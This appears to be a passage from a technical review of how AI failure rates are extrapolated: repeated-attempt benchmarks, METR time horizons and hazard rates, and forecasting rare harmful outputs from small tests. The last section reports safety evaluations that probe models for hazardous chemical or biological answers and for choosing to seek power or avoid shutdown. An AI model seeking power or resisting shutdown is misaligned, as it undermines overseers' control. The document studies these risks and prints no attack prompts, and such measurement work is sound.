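### Two data sets that match and then part

Singh and Singh illustrate the theorem with two benchmarks that cannot be told apart using n attempts per problem. In the first, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k+1). In the second, the problems fall into a finite number of groups, each with a single success probability. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a classical method for calculating integrals, gives the probabilities and group sizes that make the averages of p, p^2, and so on up to p^n match those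 of the first benchmark. Even the hardest group has a success probability above zero, so the second benchmark's failure rate eventually falls exponentially.

For n = 3, two equal groups with success probabilities of 21.1% and 78.9% are enough. In both benchmarks, 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes in three attempts each have a chance of exactly 25%.

| Attempts k | Evenly spread: failure rate | Two groups: failure rate |
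|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1 in 41 billion |

In Singh and Singh's example, n = 64, and 33 groups are enough to match the evenly spread benchmark. The hardest group has a success probability of about 1 in 780, so the failure rate starts to fall exponentially only after roughly a thousand attempts. At k = 1,000, all the distributions that match the evenly spread benchmark at n = 64 give failure rates between 0.091% and 0.111%. At k = 10,000, the grouped benchmark's failure rate is about ten thousand times lower than the evenly spread one's. Here the measurements constrain the curve well beyond n, but not indefinitely.

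The argument also holds without grouping. Singh and Singh construct two smooth densities that match at n attempts but have exponents of 1 and 2, so even if we assume a power law, we can't determine its exponent from the counts with certainty.

### How wide the range is on real problems

To measure the effect, Singh and Singh treated the success rates from the 10,000 real attempts as the true rates. They calculated the results that an unlimited number of such problems would give with 16 or 64 attempts each, then found the lowest and highest failure rates at k = 1,000 compatible with those results.

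| Model and benchmark | Failure at 1,000, from 10,000 attempts | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts, the highest possible rate is about 1.5 times the lowest for CodeContests and more than 2,600 times the lowest for the larger model on MATH. With 64 attempts, the range nearly closes in all four cases. Singh and Singh chose these cases for contrast, so the cases don't show how wide the range would be elsewhere. In simulations where they changed only the easy problems, the relative width of the range at 64 attempts still varied by a factor of more than 10^16.

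The ranges also leave out the uncertainty from testing only 127 to 140 problems. Singh and Singh give a simple interval that includes it. If the failure rate after n attempts is q, the rate after k > n attempts is at most q, which happens when the model solves each problem either always or never, and at least q^(k/n), which happens when all problems are equally hard. Adding the statistical uncertainty in q widens the interval. For Llama-3-8B on MATH with 16 attempts, it typically runs from essentially zero to about 42%. The interval uses only the share of problems with no success, so a better method could narrow it, but Singh and Singh haven't yet built one.

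### How beta forecasts have done

Singh and Singh also fitted a beta-binomial model to the results that 64 attempts per problem would give, and compared its forecast for k = 1,000 with an estimate from the full 10,000 attempts. For this comparison they used the Jeffreys convention, which adds half a success and half a failure to every problem's record, so that a problem with no successes counts as very hard instead of impossible. The forecast failure rate was 6% too high for CodeContests, and 33% and 43% too high for the two models on MATH.

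For GSM8K the forecast was 0.001%, and the estimate was 0.21%, with a 95% interval from 0.09% to 0.38%. The forecast was at least 85 times too low, even compared with the bottom of the interval. The convention didn't cause this error, because every GSM8K problem in this set had at least one success. (The public data contain 127 of the 128 problems, apparently without the one that had the wrong answer.) One problem was solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts, and each of the others was solved in more than 20% of attempts. That one problem accounts for practically all the remaining failures. A beta distribution has only two parameters, and the 126 easy problems determine both, so the fitted distribution gives almost no probability to a problem this hard.

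Singh and Singh fitted their model without Kazdan and colleagues' extra attempts at hard problems, which might have helped. But Kazdan and colleagues scored forecasts by squared error in pass@k, and this miss would barely affect that score, because 99.999% and 99.79% differ by only 0.2 percentage points. Someone deciding whether to rely on repeated attempts would care about the difference between one failure in 100,000 and one in 500.

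*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) allows more complicated distributions of difficulty by mixing up to four beta distributions and using BIC to choose how many. It covers 104 combinations of model and benchmark, all in competition mathematics or graduate-level questions, with 80 recorded attempts per task. A single beta distribution had the best BIC in 95% of the fits.

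That result is weak evidence that difficulty really follows a beta distribution. With 30 tasks, a second component has to raise the log-likelihood by about 5.1 to justify the three parameters it adds. A single hard problem with no successes in five attempts can't raise it that much, because the AI could easily fail a moderately difficult problem five times too.

The forecasts were still useful. Tironi and colleagues scored the forecasts of the average of pass@1 to pass@k, for k larger than the number of attempts they gave the model, against all 80 attempts. The simple alternative treats each problem's observed success rate as its true probability of success.

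| Benchmarks | Beta mixture: average error | Observed shares: average error |
|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics contests, 30 tasks each | 2.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Five other mathematics contests, 30 to 53 tasks each | 2.1 points | 2.4 points |
| Graduate-level questions, 3,600 tasks | 0.4 points | 4.6 points |

The mixture's advantage was largest with 3,600 tasks, which is enough to estimate the distribution well. Direct counting was more accurate than the mixture on all three collections once each task had at least k attempts, so Tironi and colleagues recommend using the mixture only when k is larger than the number of attempts. With 30 tasks and five attempts each, their 95% intervals for pass@60 were 25 percentage points wide on average. For all 20 models they checked, the pass@60 values computed from the full 80 attempts fell inside these intervals.

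These tests reach only k = 80, at most 16 times the number of attempts used to fit the model, and they too measure error in percentage points. They support using a beta distribution to extrapolate an average success rate modestly, but they don't show whether the distribution gets the last fraction of a percent right at k = 1,000.

### Three numbers to keep apart

Singh and Singh recommend that a report on repeated attempts distinguish measurements, the failure rates compatible with them, and model predictions. For k ≤ n, the direct estimate needs no assumption about difficulty. For k > n, the report should give the range of compatible failure rates, then any forecast, along with the distribution it assumes and the forecast's record on held-out data. The report should also describe the prompt, the limits on each attempt and the scoring, because changing any of these changes the success probabilities.

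The GSM8K case shows how the three can differ. A team that makes 64 attempts at each of the 127 problems has a 92% chance of never solving the hard one, in which case it would measure a failure rate of 1 in 127, or 0.8%, at k = 64. If that problem is impossible, the rate stays at 0.8% as k grows. If its success probability is 1%, which would still produce 64 straight failures about half the time, the rate is practically zero by k = 1,000. The beta-binomial forecast of 0.001% and the true rate of about 0.2% both lie between these extremes. To choose between them, the team needs a few thousand more attempts at the unsolved problem, rather than more problems or a better curve.

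## Does an agent's failure rate follow a power law in task length?

A model can attempt the same problem repeatedly, but a longer task is always a different task. To put different tasks on one scale, METR measures how long a skilled person needs for each, then looks at how an agent's success rate falls as that time grows. The time horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, so it is an amount of human labour. As METR (2026) points out in a post on the measure's limitations, it isn't the length of time an AI can work on its own.

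### The curve METR fits

METR's suite has about 230 tasks, most of them in software, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. An agent typically attempts each task eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. A research note by METR (2026) sets out the model, in which the logarithm of the odds of success is a straight line in the logarithm of human time t:

ln(p/(1−p)) = β·(ln h − ln t).

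Here p is the chance of success, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the line. Solving for p gives

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

so the odds of failure, (1−p)/p, are (t/h)^β. They rise as a power law in task length, and the odds of success fall as a power law with exponent β. If β = 1, a task ten times as long has ten times the odds of failure. If β = 0.6, it has only four times the odds.

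The failure rate can't follow a power law over all task lengths, because it can't exceed 100%. METR assumes that the odds of failure equal (t/h)^β, then fits h and β for each agent by maximum likelihood. On tasks much shorter than h, the odds and the failure rate are almost equal, so the failure rate is also close to (t/h)^β. On tasks much longer than h, the success rate is close to (t/h)^(−β).

### A half-life instead

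*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* starts from a mechanism. If a task is a chain of steps, the agent must get every step right, and each minute of human work carries the same risk, then success falls exponentially:

p = 2^(−t/h).

Each additional h of work halves the chance of success, so doubling a task's length squares that chance. This curve has one parameter, while METR's has two.

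One way to compare the two curves is by the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. This ratio is 0.32 under a constant hazard rate. Under METR's curve it is 4^(−1/β), or 0.25 when β = 1. When Ord wrote the paper, the best agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given the noise.

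The table compares the curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. One is a Weibull, p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ), where h is the 50% horizon.

| Curve | Failure on a 6-minute task | Success on a 600-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 7% | 0.1% |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 9% | 9% |
| METR's curve, β = 0.6 | 20% | 20% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 16% | 6% |

On short tasks, all four failure rates are close to power laws in t, with exponents of 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.6. On long tasks their shapes differ too, and the constant hazard differs most from the others. It predicts a success rate at ten hours about ninety times lower than METR's curve with β = 1 does, although the two differ by only two percentage points at six minutes.

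### Hazards that seem to fall

Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter κ was below 1 for every model he tested, which means the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans who attempted the same tasks. At κ = 0.6, an agent's hazard rate falls to 40% of its earlier value by the time the agent is ten times as far into a task. At κ = 0.37, a person's falls to 23%. Hamilton interprets this to mean that a person who understands a task well enough to survive the first few minutes rarely fails later, while an AI keeps making random errors throughout. More capable models had lower hazard rates overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value.

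Hamilton also compared the Weibull with METR's curve by BIC, and each curve fitted better for seven models. The two curves are nearly identical in the middle of the data and separate only in the tails. He estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell them apart there.

These results changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote that AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The Weibull's better fit alone wasn't enough, since a Weibull always fits at least as well as an exponential. He was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5's fitted κ was about the same as other agents', because its outstanding 50% horizon and ordinary 80% horizon are what a low, human-like κ would produce. He suspected that the data for any one model are too noisy to estimate its κ well.

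### Why the curve can't show a falling hazard

Each METR task has only one length, and testers record only whether the agent finished it, so nobody observes how the agent's hazard rate changes during a task. Hamilton infers a falling hazard by comparing short tasks with long ones, but the average success rate over tasks of different difficulty can decay more slowly than the success rate on any single task. The 2025 half-life paper warned in a footnote that this could make the hazard appear to fall. The human curve has the same problem because it pools people of different ability.

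Zhao makes the warning exact. If β is at or below 1, METR's curve is the average of some mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. The case β = 1 is the gamma mix from the discussion of averaging, with α = 1 and θ = 1/h. For example, if an agent's hazard rates follow an exponential distribution across tasks, with a mean of one failure per hour, its average success rate is exactly METR's curve with a one-hour horizon. Published figures make the condition easy to check, because β is at or below 1 whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon.

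Zhao's argument also covers rising hazards. Suppose each task has its own Weibull curve with the same shape w, and tasks differ only in how high their hazard is. Then METR's curve with slope β can come from any w of at least β, but no smaller w. A Weibull fit with κ = 0.6 likewise shows only that w is at least 0.6, so the hazard within each task could fall (w = 0.8), stay constant (w = 1) or rise (w = 2). When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, the Weibull fit gave κ = 0.53, which an analyst could easily have taken as evidence of a steeply falling hazard.

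### What a second run adds

Running each task twice separates these cases, provided the two runs are independent. In Zhao's model, an agent succeeds on a task with difficulty Z with probability exp(−Z·(t/s)^w), where s is a constant. The chance that two runs both succeed is the square of this, exp(−2Z·(t/s)^w), which equals

exp(−Z·(2^(1/w)·t/s)^w).

For a given Z, the chance that two runs both succeed on a task equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/w) times as long. The same holds after averaging over Z, so the curve for two successes is the ordinary curve shifted towards shorter tasks by a factor of 2^(1/w). This factor is 2 if the hazard is constant, more than 2 if it falls and less than 2 if it rises.

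For an agent with β = 0.8, a single run succeeds on half of the tasks of length h. If the agent attempts each task twice, both runs succeed on 33% of them when w = 0.8, 36% when w = 1 and 43% when w = 2. If runs on the same task mostly succeed or fail together, tasks of equal length must differ greatly in difficulty. Those differences flatten the average curve, so each task's own curve must be steeper than the average.

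Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at METR's runs of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. For 83% of the pairings of an AI with a task, every run had the same result. Nguyen and Fithian would expect about 60% if the runs were independent and all tasks of the same length were equally hard.

Zhao used METR's repeated runs to estimate w. On the newer version of the suite, ten agents had horizons of at least 100 minutes, and their estimated w ranged from 1.3 to 2.8. The 95% interval excluded a constant or falling hazard for nine of these ten agents, and for all five agents with horizons that long on the older version. Zhao found no significant evidence of a falling hazard in any version of the analysis.

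This evidence has two weak points. First, runs that testers launch together may share a fault, which makes their outcomes match and inflates w. When Zhao used only pairs of runs from different batches, the result held for all five agents on the older suite but only three of the five he could test on the newer one. Second, the result depends on where the human times came from. When only tasks that people had been timed completing were included, the interval excluded a constant hazard for three of five agents on the older suite and none of the ten on the newer one.

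### A long task may not begin like a short one

Even a perfect estimate of w would describe what happens within a task only if the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. End-of-task results generally can't test it, because they provide only one completion rate for each task length. If those rates fall as tasks get longer, a single survival curve will always fit them, whatever happens early in the long tasks. Testing the assumption requires recording whether the agent is still on track at a fixed checkpoint, in tasks of different lengths that begin identically.

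Zhao built such tasks from arithmetic. The model receives a starting number and two lists, multiplies the number by the first entry of one list, adds the first entry of the other, and repeats with the next entries. A 24-step task is the first half of a 48-step task. In each of four preregistered experiments, a small open-weight model attempted 100 new problems eight times at each length. The table shows how much less often the model got the shared steps right in the longer task.

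| Experiment | Model | Lengths | Drop on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| Replication, same settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended at step 24, compared with 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The prefix assumption failed in every experiment.

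Longer input was the main cause of the drop in score. In the third experiment, giving the model lists of 48 entries instead of 24, while still asking for 24 steps, lowered its score by 11.5 points. Asking for 48 steps lowered it by only another 1.3 points, which could be chance. A sentence that Zhao added to some prompts seems to have helped slightly. Longer lists also caused the second model's largest drop (16.9 points), but asking for more steps lowered its score by a further 11.4.

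The checkpoints also showed how the hazard changed within a run, without any assumption about other task lengths. If the hazard were constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot it was 50 percentage points lower than that on average, so the hazard rose in the second half on at least some problems. The estimate from end-of-task results exaggerated the rise. In the replication with recommended settings, the same method gave a w of 7.45 when applied only to whether each run had finished, and 4.20 when applied to checkpoints within the runs.

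In METR's data, then, w above 1 could have two explanations. Agents may become more error-prone as they work, or longer tasks may be harder from the start, perhaps because they come with longer instructions or more code to read. Zhao doesn't claim to know which. His experiments used short arithmetic chains and two small models, with no tools and nothing like a software project, and he kept his own dated records instead of registering his plans with an outside body. But the experiments show that an assumption behind every claim about hazards within METR's tasks can fail badly.

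### Is the line straight?

The odds of failure follow a power law in human time only if the log-odds plotted against log time form a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log time with a smooth rising curve, shared by all the AIs, and estimated its shape from the data together with each AI's ability. The curve was nearly flat for tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to straight elsewhere. Longer tasks in that range were hardly more difficult for an AI, so an agent whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both increases are tenfold.

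They tested this on whole families of related tasks left out of the fit. Both of their models beat a straight line on all twelve scores. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the fits were nearly the same for the strongest AIs. A single exponent therefore describes the strongest agents fairly well, but it misses a bend in the line that matters for weaker ones.

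Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, which makes the estimate of β too low. People completed some tasks under timed conditions, but for 29% of the tasks METR relied on an expert's estimate. In the newer suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times (METR, 2026). METR estimates in its research note that 80% of individual human timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four. If a task recorded as ten minutes really takes forty, an agent that fails it appears to be failing a short task.

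A few odd failures on easy tasks also make the fitted curve shallower. In an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6's results, METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this could only improve the agent's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper without the early failures. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

METR also tried giving every agent the same β. This version predicted left-out task families better than any alternative, including one with a separate β for each agent. Much of the apparent difference in β between agents is therefore probably noise.

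### A second data set with a steeper curve

Project Euler is a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, analysed 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 of its problems. They measured each problem's difficulty by the geometric mean of the five fastest human solving times.

Their results look much more like a half-life. For each system, they sorted the problems into six groups by how long they take humans and fitted an exponential to the groups' average success rates. The median r² across 22 systems was 0.92. For GPT-5.4, r² was 0.994 and the half-life was 4.1 hours, close to the 50% horizon of 4.3 hours from METR's method.

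An r² from six points is weak evidence for a particular shape, and the fit left out groups with no successes. GPT-5.4's estimated half-life also ranged from 3.8 to 5.0 hours depending on how the problems were grouped. The 50% and 80% horizons that Holmes and Schmitt list for 19 systems are more informative. In every case, the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. By Zhao's check, β is above 1 for all 19, so a mixture of constant hazards can't produce these fitted curves.

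METR's curve is as steep as an exponential at the 50% point when β is about 1.4, so a system with a true half-life should have a fitted β near 1.4. The listed horizons imply a β of about 1.2 for GPT-5.4, 1.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.5 for GPT-5.2. Several weaker systems have a β above 2, so their success rates fall faster than an exponential at the 50% point.

On METR's suite, Zhao's fits give a β of about 0.6 for Opus 4.6 and 0.7 for GPT-5.2, less than half as steep as on Project Euler. The model names are the same in both data sets, so most of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Project Euler problems are all of one kind, and the site times everyone the same way. METR's tasks cover many topics, and their human times are noisier. A mixed collection with noisy times should produce a shallow curve even if each kind of task has a steep one.

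How human time is measured can also change β. When it was based on the fifty fastest solvers instead of the five fastest, GPT-5.4's 50% horizon grew from 4.3 to 107 hours, possibly in part because slower solvers started days after a problem appeared. Its β fell from 1.2 to about 0.8, below the threshold in Zhao's check, while β stayed above 1 for Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What happens to the 80% and 99% horizons

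METR fitted about a dozen curves to Opus 4.6's results, including a Weibull, a curve with thicker tails and simple moving averages. Across these curves, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by about 2. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, because its confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction.

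Horizons at higher reliability levels depend much more on the choice of curve. The table uses Zhao's estimates for Opus 4.6 (a 50% horizon of 664 minutes and a β of 0.61) and adds three other curves with the same 50% horizon. The Weibull curve also has the same steepness at that point.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Failure on a 10-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.6 hours | 10 minutes | 1.0% |
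| METR's curve, β = 1 | 2.8 hours | 7 minutes | 1.5% |
| METR's curve, β = 0.61 | 1.1 hours | 20 seconds | 7.3% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.44 | 50 minutes | 2.5 seconds | 10.5% |

Across the rows, the 80% horizon varies by a factor of about four and the 99% horizon by a factor of more than 200. METR's data fit the lower two rows better, but if noisy human times and a few odd failures explain the shallow slope, the truth could be closer to the upper two. One of METR's alternatives assumes that agents fail at least 0.5% of the time however short the task is, in which case no task is short enough for 99.9% reliability.

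Because repeated runs on the same task usually have the same outcome, an average success rate of 80% at a given length probably means that the agent succeeds nearly every time on most of those tasks and almost never on the rest. A user therefore can't raise 80% to 99% by retrying the same task, as they could if attempts were independent.

Testers can measure the last column directly instead of extrapolating. A few hundred different ten-minute tasks would easily distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 7%. To have an 80% chance of telling 7.3% from 10.5%, testers would need about 460 tasks with one run each, twice as many as METR's suite contains at all lengths.

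## Can a small test forecast rare failures in wide use?

A few hundred tasks are enough to measure a failure rate of 7%. But some failures, such as a chatbot giving instructions for a weapon, matter even if they happen once in ten million queries, and ordinary tests are too small to catch them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mostly from the AI company Anthropic, that test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

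### What a test without failures proves

If every query has the same chance p of failing, then n independent queries all succeed with probability (1−p)^n, which is about e^(−pn). This probability falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if testers see no failures in n queries, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The bound requires only that the test queries are independent and come from the same mix as the later ones, so it doesn't depend on the shape of any curve.

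The failure rate could be anywhere below the 3/n bound. After 1,000 queries without a failure, it could be zero or 0.3%, and 0.3% would mean three million failures in a billion queries. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion queries without a failure.

Much larger tests have the same problem. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying real conversations with an unreleased model. The method can't measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A million replayed conversations have only a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million, but a billion conversations would include about a hundred.

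A clean record is also weaker evidence when someone can keep trying. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that has to pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task. Testers start the agent ten times at each milestone, and it never passes one. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, testers can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 milestone attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that conclusion for only 10 attempts.

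### Scoring the queries that did not fail

An ordinary test records only whether each response was bad. Jones and colleagues instead measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both get safe responses, but one might have a 1 in 100 chance of a bad response and the other 1 in 100 million. These probabilities therefore give information about risk even when the test produces no bad responses.

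Most of the experiments calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, a calculation that takes a single pass through the model. A smaller experiment sampled 100 or more responses to each query and counted the harmful ones.

They convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises from minus infinity to plus infinity as p goes from 0 to 1. A probability of 1 in 100 million has a score of −2.9, 1 in 100 has −1.5, and 1 in 2 has 0.4. They then rank the scores. In a test of m queries, about i/(m+1) of all queries should score at least as high as the i-th highest. For the ten highest scores, they fit a straight line by least squares:

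ln(share of queries above ψ) = B − A·ψ.

The worst of n deployment queries should have roughly the score that one query in n exceeds. Setting the share of queries above that score to 1/n gives the forecast ψ(n) = (B + ln n)/A.

### A power law in a logarithm

Converting the forecast back into a probability gives

−ln p(n) = e^(−B/A) · n^(−1/A).

This is a power law with exponent 1/A, but it links the number of queries, n, to the logarithm of the worst query's failure probability, p. Suppose one test query in 100 has a failure probability of at least 1 in 100 million, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in a million. As n grows from 100 to 1,000, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 18.4 to 13.8, and the law predicts that it will fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in n. The last column shows what would happen if p itself followed a power law through the same two points.

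| Queries n | −ln p | Worst query's probability | If p were a power law in n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 10.4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 7.8 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 million | 5.8 | 1 in 340 | 100% |
| 1 billion | 2.5 | 1 in 12 | over 100%, which is impossible |

The formula has the same form as the curve that Brown and colleagues fitted to pass@k. When pass@k is near 1, the failure rate in their curve, 1 − pass@k, also follows a power law. That doesn't carry over here because the worst query's probability is usually far below 1. The average failure rate per query doesn't change with n, but a larger deployment includes more extreme queries.

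The same line also gives a forecast of the share of queries whose probability of producing the behaviour exceeds some threshold. In the example, about one query in 6.6 million has at least a 1% chance of producing it. A third forecast is the chance that at least one response in the whole deployment is bad, which can be high even if no single query is risky. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a bad response, the chance of at least one is 63%.

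### Why the tail might be straight

The argument for a straight line comes from the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem in extreme value theory. Suppose we repeatedly take the highest of n independent draws from one distribution. If the distribution of these maxima, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a fixed shape as n grows, then by the theorem it must take one of three shapes. Power-law tails lead to the Fréchet distribution, and tails that end at a maximum value often lead to the reversed Weibull. Many tails in between, including those of the exponential, normal and lognormal distributions, lead to the Gumbel. For these, a plot of the log share against the score is close to a straight line far enough out.

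The theorem doesn't determine which of the three applies to a given model, and for some distributions the maxima converge to none of them. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel. They reason that searching through more queries for the worst one resembles training a model for longer, and that training reduces a model's loss as a power law. This is only an analogy, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

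Even in the Gumbel case, the line may be only approximate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) notes that normal and lognormal tails curve away from a straight line. For example, if scores were normally distributed, a line through the scores exceeded by one query in 100 and one in 1,000 would put the score exceeded by one in a million at 5.4 standard deviations above the mean. The correct figure is 4.8, so the line overestimates the risk in this case, but it underestimates the risk for tails heavier than an exponential.

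### How the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of misuse and of misaligned actions. For misuse, they took 19 requests for hazardous chemical or biological information, had a language model write 100,000 queries for each, and scored the queries on four Anthropic models. For misaligned actions, they gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for example, to seek power or avoid being shut down. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for deployments of mostly 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecasts with the results from the larger sets.

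Their rival model was a lognormal distribution for −ln p, which is the same as a normal distribution for the scores. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through ten highest scores | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst query's probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
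| Misuse: chance of at least one bad response | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: worst query's probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of queries above a threshold | 1.0 | 4.1 |

Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 misuse queries, made from a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The average error fell from 2.0 powers of ten with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

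Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The line underestimated the worst misuse query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the lognormal.

The comparison doesn't rule out a lognormal tail. Jones and colleagues fitted the lognormal to the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, so ordinary queries largely determined its forecast, while the line used only the ten highest scores. A lognormal fitted to the same ten might have done about as well. The result is better evidence for fitting the tail separately than for choosing one family of tails over another.

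The most realistic test used sampled responses instead of a fixed sentence and covered 10,000 queries on one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten. Assuming that the worst deployment query would be no worse than the worst test query gave an error of 0.47.

### Ten points and one population

A slope estimated from ten scores has a standard error of at least about a third of its value, even if the tail is perfectly straight. In the example, if testers know the probability at n = 1,000 exactly and only the slope is uncertain, the one-standard-error range for the worst of 100,000 queries is 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 600. For the worst of a billion queries, the range is 1 in 80 to 1 in 4.

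The experiments covered deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, although Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions of queries requires only slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot. The ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 queries cover only the range from one query in 100 to one in 1,000.

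Schwarzer and Niekum add that fitting ten scores this way gives forecasts that are too high on average, even for a perfectly straight tail. The method assumes that about one query in m exceeds the highest test score, but on a log scale that is usually rarer, so the fitted line overstates the risk. This bias probably partly explains why underestimates were less common than overestimates. It isn't a dependable safety margin, because its size depends on the tail and on how far the line extends.

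A more serious problem arises if deployment includes a kind of query that the test lacks. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, and acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. Even drawing from the same source isn't enough if a dangerous kind of query is rare. If it makes up one query in 10,000, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of missing it, but a deployment of a million will include about a hundred. A line fitted to the scores of common queries can't forecast the scores of rare ones, just as a beta distribution fitted to 126 easy problems couldn't predict the one hard problem in GSM8K.

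Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecasts were too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, they were too low by factors of 5 to 246. These factors overstate the error for larger tests, because the top ten of 44 prompts are almost a quarter of the set, which is too large a share to count as the tail. With 5,000 test prompts and other measures, such as the length of the response, most forecasts were too high.

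OpenAI's replayed conversations provide evidence on how much ordinary queries change between releases. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used them to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, then measured the rates after release. Across several releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages compared with a measured 35.2.

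Most of the large errors came from imperfect simulation, such as tools that behaved differently in the replay. The change in users' queries alone caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. This is reassuring for everyday traffic and behaviours common enough to count, but it doesn't test how queries change when attackers search for a weakness.

### Sampling rare responses more efficiently

Fitting the line requires a probability for every test query, and measuring these takes many samples when the behaviour is rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. The method alters the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more likely, samples from the altered model, and weights each harmful response to correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000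 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful response, that response counts as one thousandth. The average over all samples, with harmless responses counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original model's probability of a harmful response.

The method's estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful response 95% of the time.

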